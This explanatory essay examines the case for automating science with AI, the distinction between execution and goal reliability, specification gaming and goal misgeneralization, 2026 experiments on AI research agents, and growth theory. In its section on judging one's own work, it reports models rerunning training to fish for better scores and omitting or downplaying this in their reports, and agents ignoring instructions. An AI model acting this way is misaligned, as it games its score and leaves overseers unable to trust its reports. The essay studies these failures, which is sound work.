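# Automating scientific and technological innovation with AI: the case for it and the problem of reliability

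## The argument for automating research

Automating research means building AI systems that do the work of scientists and engineers, from choosing a question to checking the answer. Nate Soares discussed the prospect in a talk at Google when he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe. In the talk, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) argued that science and technology have changed the welfare of people and animals more than anything else in history, "for better and for worse", so automating innovation could change the world "on a scale not seen since the Industrial Revolution".

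Soares discussed this argument in a few sentences before turning to the technical problem that interested him. The argument has five premises when written out in full.

| Premise | Section that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. Innovation drives welfare: science and technology have changed how people and animals live more than any other force. | How far faster innovation would improve welfare |
| 2. Machines can match human research ability. | What it means to match human research ability, and how close machines are |
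| 3. Many such machines would speed up innovation. | Why more researchers should mean faster progress; What would still hold progress back |
| 4. Faster innovation would, on balance, improve lives. | How far faster innovation would improve welfare |
| 5. The gains depend on the machines reliably pursuing the goals that people intended. | Modelling the world and planning long projects; Making research systems pursue the intended goal; Checking what automated researchers produce; Designs that would do research without pursuing goals of their own |

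Soares says that innovation has greatly changed welfare, "for better and for worse". Chemistry, for example, produced both synthetic fertiliser and poison gas. Soares's claim doesn't establish that more innovation, arriving sooner, would improve lives, so the argument for automating research needs a separate premise for that.

The expectation that machines can do research rests partly on the view that research ability is general. MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* attributes human dominance mainly to a general capacity for reasoning, planning and science. People did not evolve separate mental organs for physics, programming and heart surgery, so a fairly small set of differences between humans and chimpanzees must account for all of these skills. If the capacity is general, a machine that had it could also work in many fields. The machine would not have to resemble a brain. Soares compares automated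 scientists with aircraft, which cannot heal or reproduce as birds do but carry heavy cargo further and faster.

A capable machine might not need to be a genius to speed up science. According to Soares, two of the main things that slow human science down are the time it takes to train a scientist and how slowly scientists can pass on what they know. If a new AI could reach the research frontier in ten minutes and share its experience and intuitions with colleagues almost at once, science might go much faster, even if the machines had no great advantage in hardware or algorithms.

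The last premise states a condition, that the machines aim at what people wanted. If they aim at something else, they will use all the abilities in the earlier steps to pursue it. MIRI expects some mismatch by default, because people cannot write down everything they care about and have to give a system an approximation. Soares illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary box that finds, for any mathematical function, an input that makes the output extremely large. He told the audience that he knew how to cause a random catastrophe with such a box but did not know how to do any good with it. He therefore thought the question of who would control advanced AI should wait until somebody knew how to get a good result from it at all.

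### Three versions

The idea is older than Soares's talk. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines still, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in *vernor vinge on the singularity*).

Soares thought that people would probably build "something like an automated scientist" within the lifetimes of his audience. He described it only as able to innovate better than humans do.

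In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a different version of the idea, which he called PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA could be one system or a collection of systems, as long as together they can carry out essentially all the human activities needed to advance science and technology. One system might write papers, another might judge whether the papers are original, and a third might allocate the work. Karnofsky expected such systems to be developed separately, each with its own customers, until a set of them covered the whole range. On this account, research could be automated without anyone building a single general intelligence, and it might be hard to say exactly when that happened.

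The third version comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he defines "powerful AI" by six properties. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote employee would, including to order materials and direct experiments. It can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or as a team. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

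These descriptions would classify real systems differently. A program that proves theorems better than any mathematician but cannot run a month of laboratory work would fall short of Amodei's definition, while for Karnofsky it could be one finished part of PASTA. A system that plans every experiment but relies on human technicians for the physical work would be acceptable to Amodei, who pictures a virtual biologist instructing people as a professor instructs graduate students. Under Karnofsky's definition, relying on technicians would mean that some of the work still needs people. The term *automated researcher* covers all three versions. It means an AI system, or a group of them, that does the whole work of research rather than a single task within it, such as running an experiment or checking a result.

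Karnofsky and Amodei also expect the speed to come from different sources. Karnofsky expects it to come from a loop in which ideas lead to more and better machines, which then produce more ideas. Today the loop depends on human minds, whose number grows slowly. Amodei expects it to come from the size and pace of the AI workforce, subject to limits such as slow experiments and missing data. He guesses that biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

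All three writers accept that the benefits depend on what the machines aim at, but they give this different weight. It is the reason Soares gave his talk. Karnofsky worried that trial-and-error training could instil odd aims without anyone noticing, such as a drive to control electric power in a system that had happened to be rewarded for doing so. Amodei's 2024 essay mostly sets the matter aside and describes a world in which things go right. He took it up in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which repeats the six properties, imagines a country of 50 million such geniuses, and puts the country's "intentions and goals" first among the things a national security adviser should worry about. He thinks training can go wrong in many ways, some of them dangerous, but rejects the view that it inevitably produces machines that seek power.

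### Agents, world models, planning and objectives

AI searches for better battery materials already produce useful results. An AI system built with the Shanghai AI Laboratory screened hundreds of thousands of substances for an additive to the liquid in iron-chromium flow batteries, which store wind and solar power, and ranked vitamin C first. According to 上观新闻's *AI提出给电池加维生素C，打破人类思维定式，助我国科学家取得突破* (2026), the researchers only half believed this result, but they tested the additive and it worked. Storage stations in two Chinese provinces now use the resulting recipe, which raised their capacity by 5% and cut costs by 20%.

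A laboratory in Berkeley has automated more of the research cycle. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) looked for solid materials that let lithium ions pass through easily. A language model proposes a composition, and robot arms in a sealed, nitrogen-filled box weigh, mix and heat the powders. X-rays then show which crystal has formed, and an electrical test measures its conductivity. Both results go back to the language model, which proposes the next batch. Over 352 samples, the number of proposals that met the standard for conductivity and purity rose from one in the first 75 to four in the last 75. People chose the family of materials and sealed the X-ray samples by hand, so the system automates several research tasks but is not an automated researcher.

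The Berkeley system is an *agent*, meaning it chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal. Its main action is to pick the next composition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) sets out the standard notation for an agent's situation. At each step, the world is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The agent then receives an observation, which reveals only part of the new state. In the laboratory, the state includes how the atoms in the powder are arranged. The observation is an X-ray pattern and a conductivity reading, from which the agent must infer what probably happened in the furnace.

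To choose well, an agent needs to predict what its actions would lead to. It does this with a *world model*, an internal representation of how its surroundings work. In the simplest version, from *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the model takes a current state and an action and returns the next state. The Shanghai team traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things carry models of the world in their heads and try out actions on them first. Researchers still disagree about what the term covers. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes an older sense, an explicit model that a program can run forward step by step, from a looser one that includes any regularities a network has learned without storing them in a distinct part. The Berkeley laboratory has something of both. Its language model learned a good deal of chemistry from its training text,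 and late in the campaign the researchers added a statistical model, fitted to all the samples so far, that predicts the purity and conductivity of untested compositions.

*Planning* is searching among possible courses of action for one that the world model predicts will achieve the goal. Soares describes it as a short program that scores outcomes with a function *U*, uses the world model to estimate the expected score E[*U* | *a*] of each action *a*, and outputs an action whose expected score is high. The program need not find the best action, because there is rarely time to examine them all. Soares says accurate prediction and clever search are "basically the whole problem of AI". In Berkeley, the statistical model proposes 40 promising compositions and the language model selects among them, which is planning one step ahead. A longer plan might include a week of work on samples that nobody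 expects to conduct well, because they would show whether the furnace temperature or the recipe was at fault.

The last of the four terms, *objective*, means what a system's choices actually aim at, which can differ from what its designers intended. The people in a battery laboratory want a material that is cheap, safe and still works after a thousand charges. The Berkeley researchers scored samples on a narrower standard, counting one as a success if its conductivity was above 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre and it had few impurities. A system that has learned from such a score may end up aiming at the score, at what the people wanted, or at something else that correlated with both during training.

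Soares warns against confusing a system's objective with its world model. The system could learn a great deal about what people want, store that knowledge in its world model and use it for prediction, without its objective changing. A machine that searches for battery materials might correctly predict that engineers would reject a material and propose it anyway.

### Two ways to be unreliable

*Execution reliability* is how dependably a system completes a task it is trying to do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows its components from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. A reliable agent gives the same result when it repeats a task (consistency) and still works when a tool times out or someone rewords the request (robustness). Its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds (predictability), and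 its failures do little damage (safety). In the battery laboratory, a safe failure might spoil a gram of powder but would not wreck a furnace.

None of these is the same as being good at the job. To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task many times, take the success rate *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Their study does not cover whether an agent has the right values.

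*Goal reliability*, which is part of that question, is how dependably a system tries to do what people intended, including in situations unlike its training. Suppose a laboratory is searching for a solid electrolyte, the layer between the two electrodes of a solid battery, and scores each sample by how easily current passes through it. The electrolyte has to carry lithium ions but block electrons, which would short-circuit the cell. If the meter cannot separate the two kinds of current, a search for the highest reading will tend to select materials that conduct electrons and are therefore useless, even if the system predicts every reading correctly and makes every sample cleanly. This is *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what it was meant to capture.

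Such a fault can stay hidden for a long time. While the machine searches among salts that hardly conduct electrons, the reading and the property that people want rise together, and nothing in its record looks wrong. They stop rising together when somebody lets it try a wider range of metals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a real case from a toy environment, in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and each box took one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them always helped the agent earn rewards. When the testers supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept expertly collecting keys it had no use for.

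*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term *goal misgeneralization* for this pattern, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that the system must have been capable of pursuing the intended goal in that setting, since otherwise the fault is a lack of ability. A battery machine that cannot distinguish ions from electrons therefore has a capability problem. If its world model contains the difference but the difference doesn't affect its choices, the problem lies in its goal.

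Ngo and colleagues point out that an agent that plans with a more accurate model of the world will make fewer mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, but if it scores its plans wrongly, it will pursue the wrong thing more competently. Soares adds that errors in a world model tend to limit themselves, because they lower the system's score, which pushes it to correct them, and because false beliefs make its plans less effective. An error in the objective doesn't lower the score the system gives itself. He illustrates this with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron long after it should have stopped.

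Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure something close to this distinction. They run a model on the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, which changes (error = bias² + variance). They interpret failures with a large bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and failures with a large variance as accidents. This only loosely matches the distinction between goal and execution reliability, because a machine with a good goal may still consistently misjudge one class of compounds. The split does show which errors repetition can reveal. If a laboratory repeats a search ten times, an erratic battery machine will give different answers and the laboratory will know that something is wrong, but a machine that aims at the meter reading may well give the same answer every time.

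## What it means to match human research ability, and how close machines are

The second premise of the argument is that machines can match human research ability. Whether they already do depends on what counts as research, which researchers they are compared with, and how much help they get from people. By December 2026, AI systems had settled several famous open problems in mathematics. But in the same year, researchers in Britain and Canada gave AI agents the questions behind two of their own unpublished papers, and rejected what the agents wrote.

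### Four degrees of automation

An *instrument*, such as a DNA sequencer, performs a research task that a person has chosen, and people interpret the result. An *assistant* works on several tasks within a project and may contribute ideas as well as labour, but people still choose the question and decide whether the answer is right. An *automated researcher* does all of this itself, from choosing the question to checking the result.

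A *self-sustaining research community* is a population of automated researchers that could keep a field going for years without people. Its members would have to decide which problems to work on, criticise and repeat one another's work, train their successors, and keep the laboratories and computers running. Human scientists can do all of this only as a group.

Many copies of a machine as good as one scientist would not automatically match a scientific community. When a chemist makes a mistake, colleagues with different training often catch it. A million copies of one model all have the same training, so they may make the same mistake, which makes their agreement weak evidence that they are right. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would face this problem if its inhabitants were copies of a single model.

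### Parts of the process and the whole

One testable threshold might be that a system matches human research ability in a field if it produces results that experts value as highly as those of a competent research group, about as often as the group would. The system would have the same money, time and equipment as the group, and no person would do any research task.

The standard here is a competent group, which is lower than the Nobel laureates Amodei compares machines with. Technicians may still carry samples, since that is not a research task, but people may not select the machine's best papers, because selection is part of research. The words "about as often" exclude a system that writes one good paper in a hundred attempts and cannot identify it.

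Under a weaker threshold, machines need only match people on each research task taken separately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has split the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each one. Such a list makes progress easy to follow, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it may have missed some tasks. The easiest to miss are probably those that connect the others, such as deciding what to do next or realising that last week's result was wrong.

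Some arithmetic shows why the connecting tasks matter. Suppose a project has ten steps and a researcher gets each one right 95% of the time. If nobody notices the errors, the project succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the researcher catches a fraction *c* of the errors and redoes those steps, each step ends up right with probability *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*c*), where *p* is 0.95. Catching half the errors raises the chance of success to 77%, and catching nine in ten raises it to 95%. Two researchers who are equally good at every step can therefore have very different success rates over a whole project if one catches more errors than the other.

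Epoch AI has also tested the models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards that Epoch AI applies to people. One staff member had earlier tried to hand over his own tasks, and the attempt failed on every one. An employer may have no use for a report that meets two thirds of the requirements, so a score of 65% does not mean that the models could take over 65% of the tasks.

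### AlphaFold, Adam and a spanning tree

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a blind contest in 2020, its typical error was about the width of an atom, and DeepMind has since released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Finding a single shape by experiment can take months. AlphaFold is far better than people at this research task, but it is a tool. People choose the proteins, work out what a shape implies about a disease and plan the experiments that follow.

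Adam, a robot that Ross King and colleagues described in *Science* in 2009, did much more of the research process, but at a much more modest level. Biologists had not identified the genes for some known enzymes in baker's yeast. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to guess which genes were responsible. To test its guesses, it picked yeast strains that lacked those genes, grew them in its own automated laboratory and compared their growth. Technicians only had to bring supplies and take away waste. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 of the hypotheses, and King's group confirmed its conclusions by hand.

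Adam completed the loop from hypothesis to result, which AlphaFold does not do. But Adam could not have moved on to a different question, because King's group had built the question into its model of yeast. Like the Berkeley battery laboratory, Adam does more than an assistant usually does but falls short of an automated researcher.

The third case comes from computer science. Given a network of *n* points and *m* links, each with a numerical weight, the minimum-spanning-tree problem is to find the set of links with the smallest total weight that joins every point. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan found a method whose running time grows in proportion to *m*, but it relies on random choices. Bernard Chazelle published the fastest method without random choices that had a known running time in 2000. It takes time proportional to *m* · α(*m*, *n*), where α is a function that grows so slowly that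 it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. Two years later Pettie and Ramachandran published a method that is as fast as any method without random choices can be, up to a constant factor, but they could not say how fast that is.

*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Khanna, Putterman and Song (23 November 2026), removed the extra factor. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three credited the main ideas entirely to the model GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), from the same month, credits AI with a smaller role, in which models helped develop some of the proofs and draft the text.

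AI acted as an assistant in both papers, although in the spanning-tree paper it supplied the part that usually earns the credit. Choosing that problem took little judgement because it was already famous, so without its three authors the project would have lacked only someone to check the proof. In mathematics, a computer can often do that. The shortest-path paper comes with files in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step of a proof. An assistant that invents proofs and has them checked by machine is close to being an automated researcher, at least for well-known problems. Biologists and machine-learning researchers have no equivalent of Lean for checking their results.

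### Four experiments on AI research

Researchers have tried to measure how much of a research project AI can do alone, mostly in machine learning, where an agent can run experiments entirely on a computer. The results of four experiments published in 2026 seem to differ widely.

In March, Chris Lu and colleagues described the AI Scientist in *Nature*. The system, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, produces ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025, the team submitted three of the system's papers for blind review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. One scored above the bar for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand.

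Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced *shadow evaluations* in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's own authors grade the result. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question. The study used two papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other on detecting when the data fed to a model that works on tables no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget.

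*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI models can invent a new training method. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each on graphics processors (GPUs) and told them to develop a new method of post-training, the further training a language model gets after learning from text. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

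The most favourable result came in the same month from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well 20 models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight machine-learning problems. A separate AI wrote all the code.

| Experiment | Models | What people supplied | Standard of comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | Models available by early 2025 | A broad topic, and the choice of papers to submit | Workshop reviewers' bar for acceptance | One of three papers passed |
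| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8; GPT-5.6 Sol in a rerun | A research question | A leading conference's standards, applied by the original authors | 2 and 1 out of 6: both rejected |
| Owen and Bye | GPT-5.6 Sol; Claude Fable 5 | A goal, a score and a strong existing method | The gain from SDPO | At most 15% of the gain |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 20 models; Claude Opus 5.5 was best | A problem, a score and a coding agent | The best expert attempt on each problem | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency |

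The AI Scientist's result is the weakest evidence of the four. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger batch. If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would get in about half the time. Acceptance is partly luck even at leading conferences. Kirgis and colleagues cite trials in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

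The other three experiments are harder to dismiss. Their results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measure different abilities: engineering, the choice of experiments, invention, and judgement of one's own work. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the two papers that Kirgis's reviewers rejected, but it also ran the agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Those agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, such as deception. Their best methods outdid those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas did not help. The difference is that Chen and colleagues' agents could measure every attempt against public benchmarks, while Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

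### Engineering

In the shadow evaluations, the agents were strongest at engineering. They repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments, fetched reviews by email and typeset complete papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in OpenClaw, the open-source software they worked through, and the researchers patched that bug. Before the experiment, nine of eleven colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix.

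*TasteVal* has similar evidence. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 write its own code instead of describing experiments to a coding agent, its efficiency barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.80 times that of the best expert, so writing code did not limit its performance on problems of that size.

Owen and Bye's results are less favorable to the models. Two newer ones, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper and showed signs of remembering it, so they should have needed only to rebuild a known method. Astra based its entry on a partial reconstruction of SDPO and got the highest score, but it was below the original's. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 did not match the paper's score even when Epoch AI gave it the text.

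Getting code to run and getting an idea to work are different skills. A crashed program produces an error message. When a training method runs without errors but improves nothing, the researcher has to find out whether it contains a subtle mistake, has the wrong settings, or is just a bad idea. Kirgis's agents were good at dealing with crashes, but Epoch AI's test also required this harder kind of diagnosis.

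### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn define skill at choosing experiments as efficiency. The model and the expert each have 40 hours on one H100, a powerful GPU. Their final scores usually differ, so the comparison uses the lower of the two, *s*, and the *compute multiplier* is

*M* = (GPU hours the expert needed to reach *s*) / (GPU hours the model needed to reach *s*).

If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert ended with after 40, *M* is 2. The overall *M* is a geometric mean across runs and problems. For Opus 5.5 it was 2.3, which is like matching the expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. The standard was demanding, since at least two experts attempted each problem and only the best attempt counted. The 24 experts had worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. On average, a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 and an expert's attempt cost $9,123.

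*M* measures speed, which has grown faster than the quality of the final result. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two can grow at different rates because progress on a problem usually slows down. If an expert's last 20 hours brought only a small improvement, a model that finds the same improvement early saves a lot of computing without reaching a much higher final score.

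Some of the skill seems to come from predicting results, since a researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 past experiments, along with the earlier scores from each run, and had them predict the next score. The best models have closed about half of the gap between naively guessing that the score will not change and the estimated limit that random noise sets on prediction. Their world models of machine learning have therefore improved.

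All the problems in *TasteVal* come with a quick, clean score, which real research often lacks. To test how much this mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, so the models had to guess what a good result would be. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither fall is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts could see the score as they worked. Still, a drop of about half in both models is consistent with the rest of the evidence. Kirgis's agents had no such score either, and reviewers of their work criticized the choice of data and experiments most.

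### Invention

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the share fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded anything outside the rules. Much of Sol's method also seems to have come from earlier work. In Owen's full report (2026), Fable 5's share was 2%, effectively no improvement.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn looked for invention by having a model sort 540 of the AI systems' entries into four classes: tuned versions of a known recipe, new combinations of known parts, entries with a modified part, and entries with a part not found in the literature. None fell into the last class, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts' entries were 20% tuned, 72% combined and 8% modified, so none of theirs contained a new part either. People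 given 40 GPU hours to raise a score apparently have little need for new ideas, so the absence of invention is stronger evidence about the problems than about the models.

The spanning-tree paper is direct evidence that a model can invent, in a field where a proof shows whether the idea works. In the shadow evaluations, both sets of authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. When those hypotheses failed, the agents needed a new way to frame the question or a better test of the old idea, but they mostly settled for something less ambitious. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded earlier ones.

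Some of Kirgis's co-authors describe this as a lack of creativity, while others say the agents were locked into what they already believed. The distinction matters in practice because a model that doesn't come up with a second idea needs different training from one that does but stays with its first.

### Judging one's own work

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failure modes, and most of them involve an agent's judgement of its own work.

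The agents misjudged the standard for publishable research. They tested ambitious ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented the lack of an effect as a finding. In the tabular-data project, an agent tried a few signals inside the model, and when none worked, it concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

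The agents also responded poorly to criticism. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but did not change the design.

The third failure was that neither agent fundamentally changed course after dropping its most ambitious aims within about ten hours, though both had days left. They could have started a fresh copy that had no information about the failed approach, but they rarely used this option to start over.

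The agents also managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected it again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent made the opposite mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

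Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. They acknowledged the rules on how long to explore and then ignored them. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the conference could have rejected them unread for that alone.

The calculation for the ten-step project assumed that a researcher who catches an error can correct it. Kirgis's agents often failed to correct errors that had been pointed out to them. The quality of their AI reviewers is hard to judge because both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

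Models also show weak judgement on tasks they do well. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the strongest human experts began by repeating an experiment to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It made up for this in other ways, but a researcher who doesn't know how much scores vary by chance can spend weeks building on an improvement that isn't real.

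In Epoch AI's test, both Sol and Fable 5 exploited noise by rerunning nearly identical training many times and keeping the best results. The best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by chance alone. The models' working notes show that they understood this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report omitted its reruns. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant deception of this kind, and their agents readily abandoned attractive claims that the data did not support. One possible reason for the difference is that Epoch AI's models had a score to beat.

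None of the experiments let the agents freely choose their own research questions. *TasteVal* deliberately excludes this ability, and *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of 15 open problems in science, gives agents a direction for follow-up work from an author of the original paper. The closest measurement is Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each with a preference from experienced researchers. Other researchers agree with those preferences about 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, that is only about two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of taste, since experts sometimes dismiss proposals that turn out well.

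On this evidence, the AI systems of 2026 work as assistants in open-ended machine-learning research. They come close to being automated researchers when someone has already picked the problem and the results can be checked with a proof checker or a reliable score.

### Small samples and newer models

Kirgis and colleagues tested two research questions in five runs, including two pilots and the rerun. Two rejections are weak statistical evidence. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two average human papers would both be rejected more than half the time. The low scores and the agents' logs, which the team spent over a hundred hours reading, are stronger evidence than the number of rejections. However, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself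 explosively, as they acknowledge in the paper and in their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

Epoch AI's test is narrower still, since it covers only one human invention and two models that had not seen it. A different paper might have been easier or harder to match. Fable 5's 2% may also understate what a model of that generation could do because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

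*TasteVal* has more runs, usually six for each model on each problem, but only eight problems. The multipliers on different problems often differ by a factor of ten or more, so the average depends heavily on the choice of problems. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and at the low end the model is barely better than the best expert. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight problems, although leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changes its result. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any single model.

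That trend suggests that results go out of date quickly. Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84, and Opus 5.5 has one of 2.3, so the newer model chooses experiments almost three times as efficiently. A shadow evaluation with Opus 5.5 might well go better, but whether it would go well is less clear, because the graders did not fault the older model's efficiency with a visible score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, the newer and older models they tested lost about the same share of their efficiency, so there is no sign yet that newer models depend less on having a score.

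The results on newer models are mixed. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning challenges in which agents have 12 hours to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target. In the same month METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One reason for the difficulty is that models may already have been trained on the answers. Epoch AI's test of invention worked only until the next models had been trained on the paper, so each new generation must be tested on a human discovery that is not in its training data.

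## Why more researchers should mean faster progress

The next premise is that large numbers of machines as capable as human researchers would speed up innovation. The case for this comes from growth theory, the branch of economics that tries to explain, for example, why average income in the United States has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years.

### Ideas and objects

Parents used to withhold fluids from children with diarrhoea, and millions of children died, many of them from dehydration. The remedy is a drink of water, minerals, salts and a little sugar in the right proportions. Each child needs a separate drink, but everyone can use the same recipe. In *Paul Romer*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2019) describes this as one of Romer's favourite examples. Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for work on how ideas cause growth. Economists call the recipe *nonrival*,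 because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Salt, computers and an hour of a doctor's time are rival, because one person's use leaves less for others.

A company can double its output of computers by building a second factory and hiring a second workforce, without inventing the computer again. Doubling the rival inputs (the factory and workers) therefore doubles output, and a better design raises it further. A new computer makes one worker more productive, while a new spreadsheet program can do the same for millions. So income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person. If researchers produce the ideas, more researchers should eventually make everybody richer.

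### The idea production function

An *idea production function* relates research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of progress. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, take theirs from earlier work by Jones and others. The version that MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is

*g*_A = *α* · *S*^λ · *A*^(−β)

- *A* is the level of technology. Economists usually measure it by productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment.
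- *g*_A is the yearly growth rate of *A*.
- *S* is research effort, counted as an effective number of researchers.
- *α* is a constant that sets the scale.
- *λ* measures how much is gained by adding researchers who work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is ¾, they make it about 1.7 times as fast.
- *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3 and λ is 1, every doubling of *A* makes the next 1% improvement eight times as costly in research effort.

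Suppose research effort grows at a constant yearly rate *g*_S. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if *S*^λ · *A*^(−β) stays constant. The first factor grows at the rate λ*g*_S and the second shrinks at the rate β*g*_A, so the two must cancel:

λ*g*_S = β*g*_A, and therefore *g*_A = λ*g*_S / β.

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) puts β at roughly 3 for the United States if λ is 1, which makes λ/β one third. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by about 1.3% a year and doubles in around 52 years. If research effort grows by 40% a year, technology eventually grows by about 13% a year and doubles in a little over five years.

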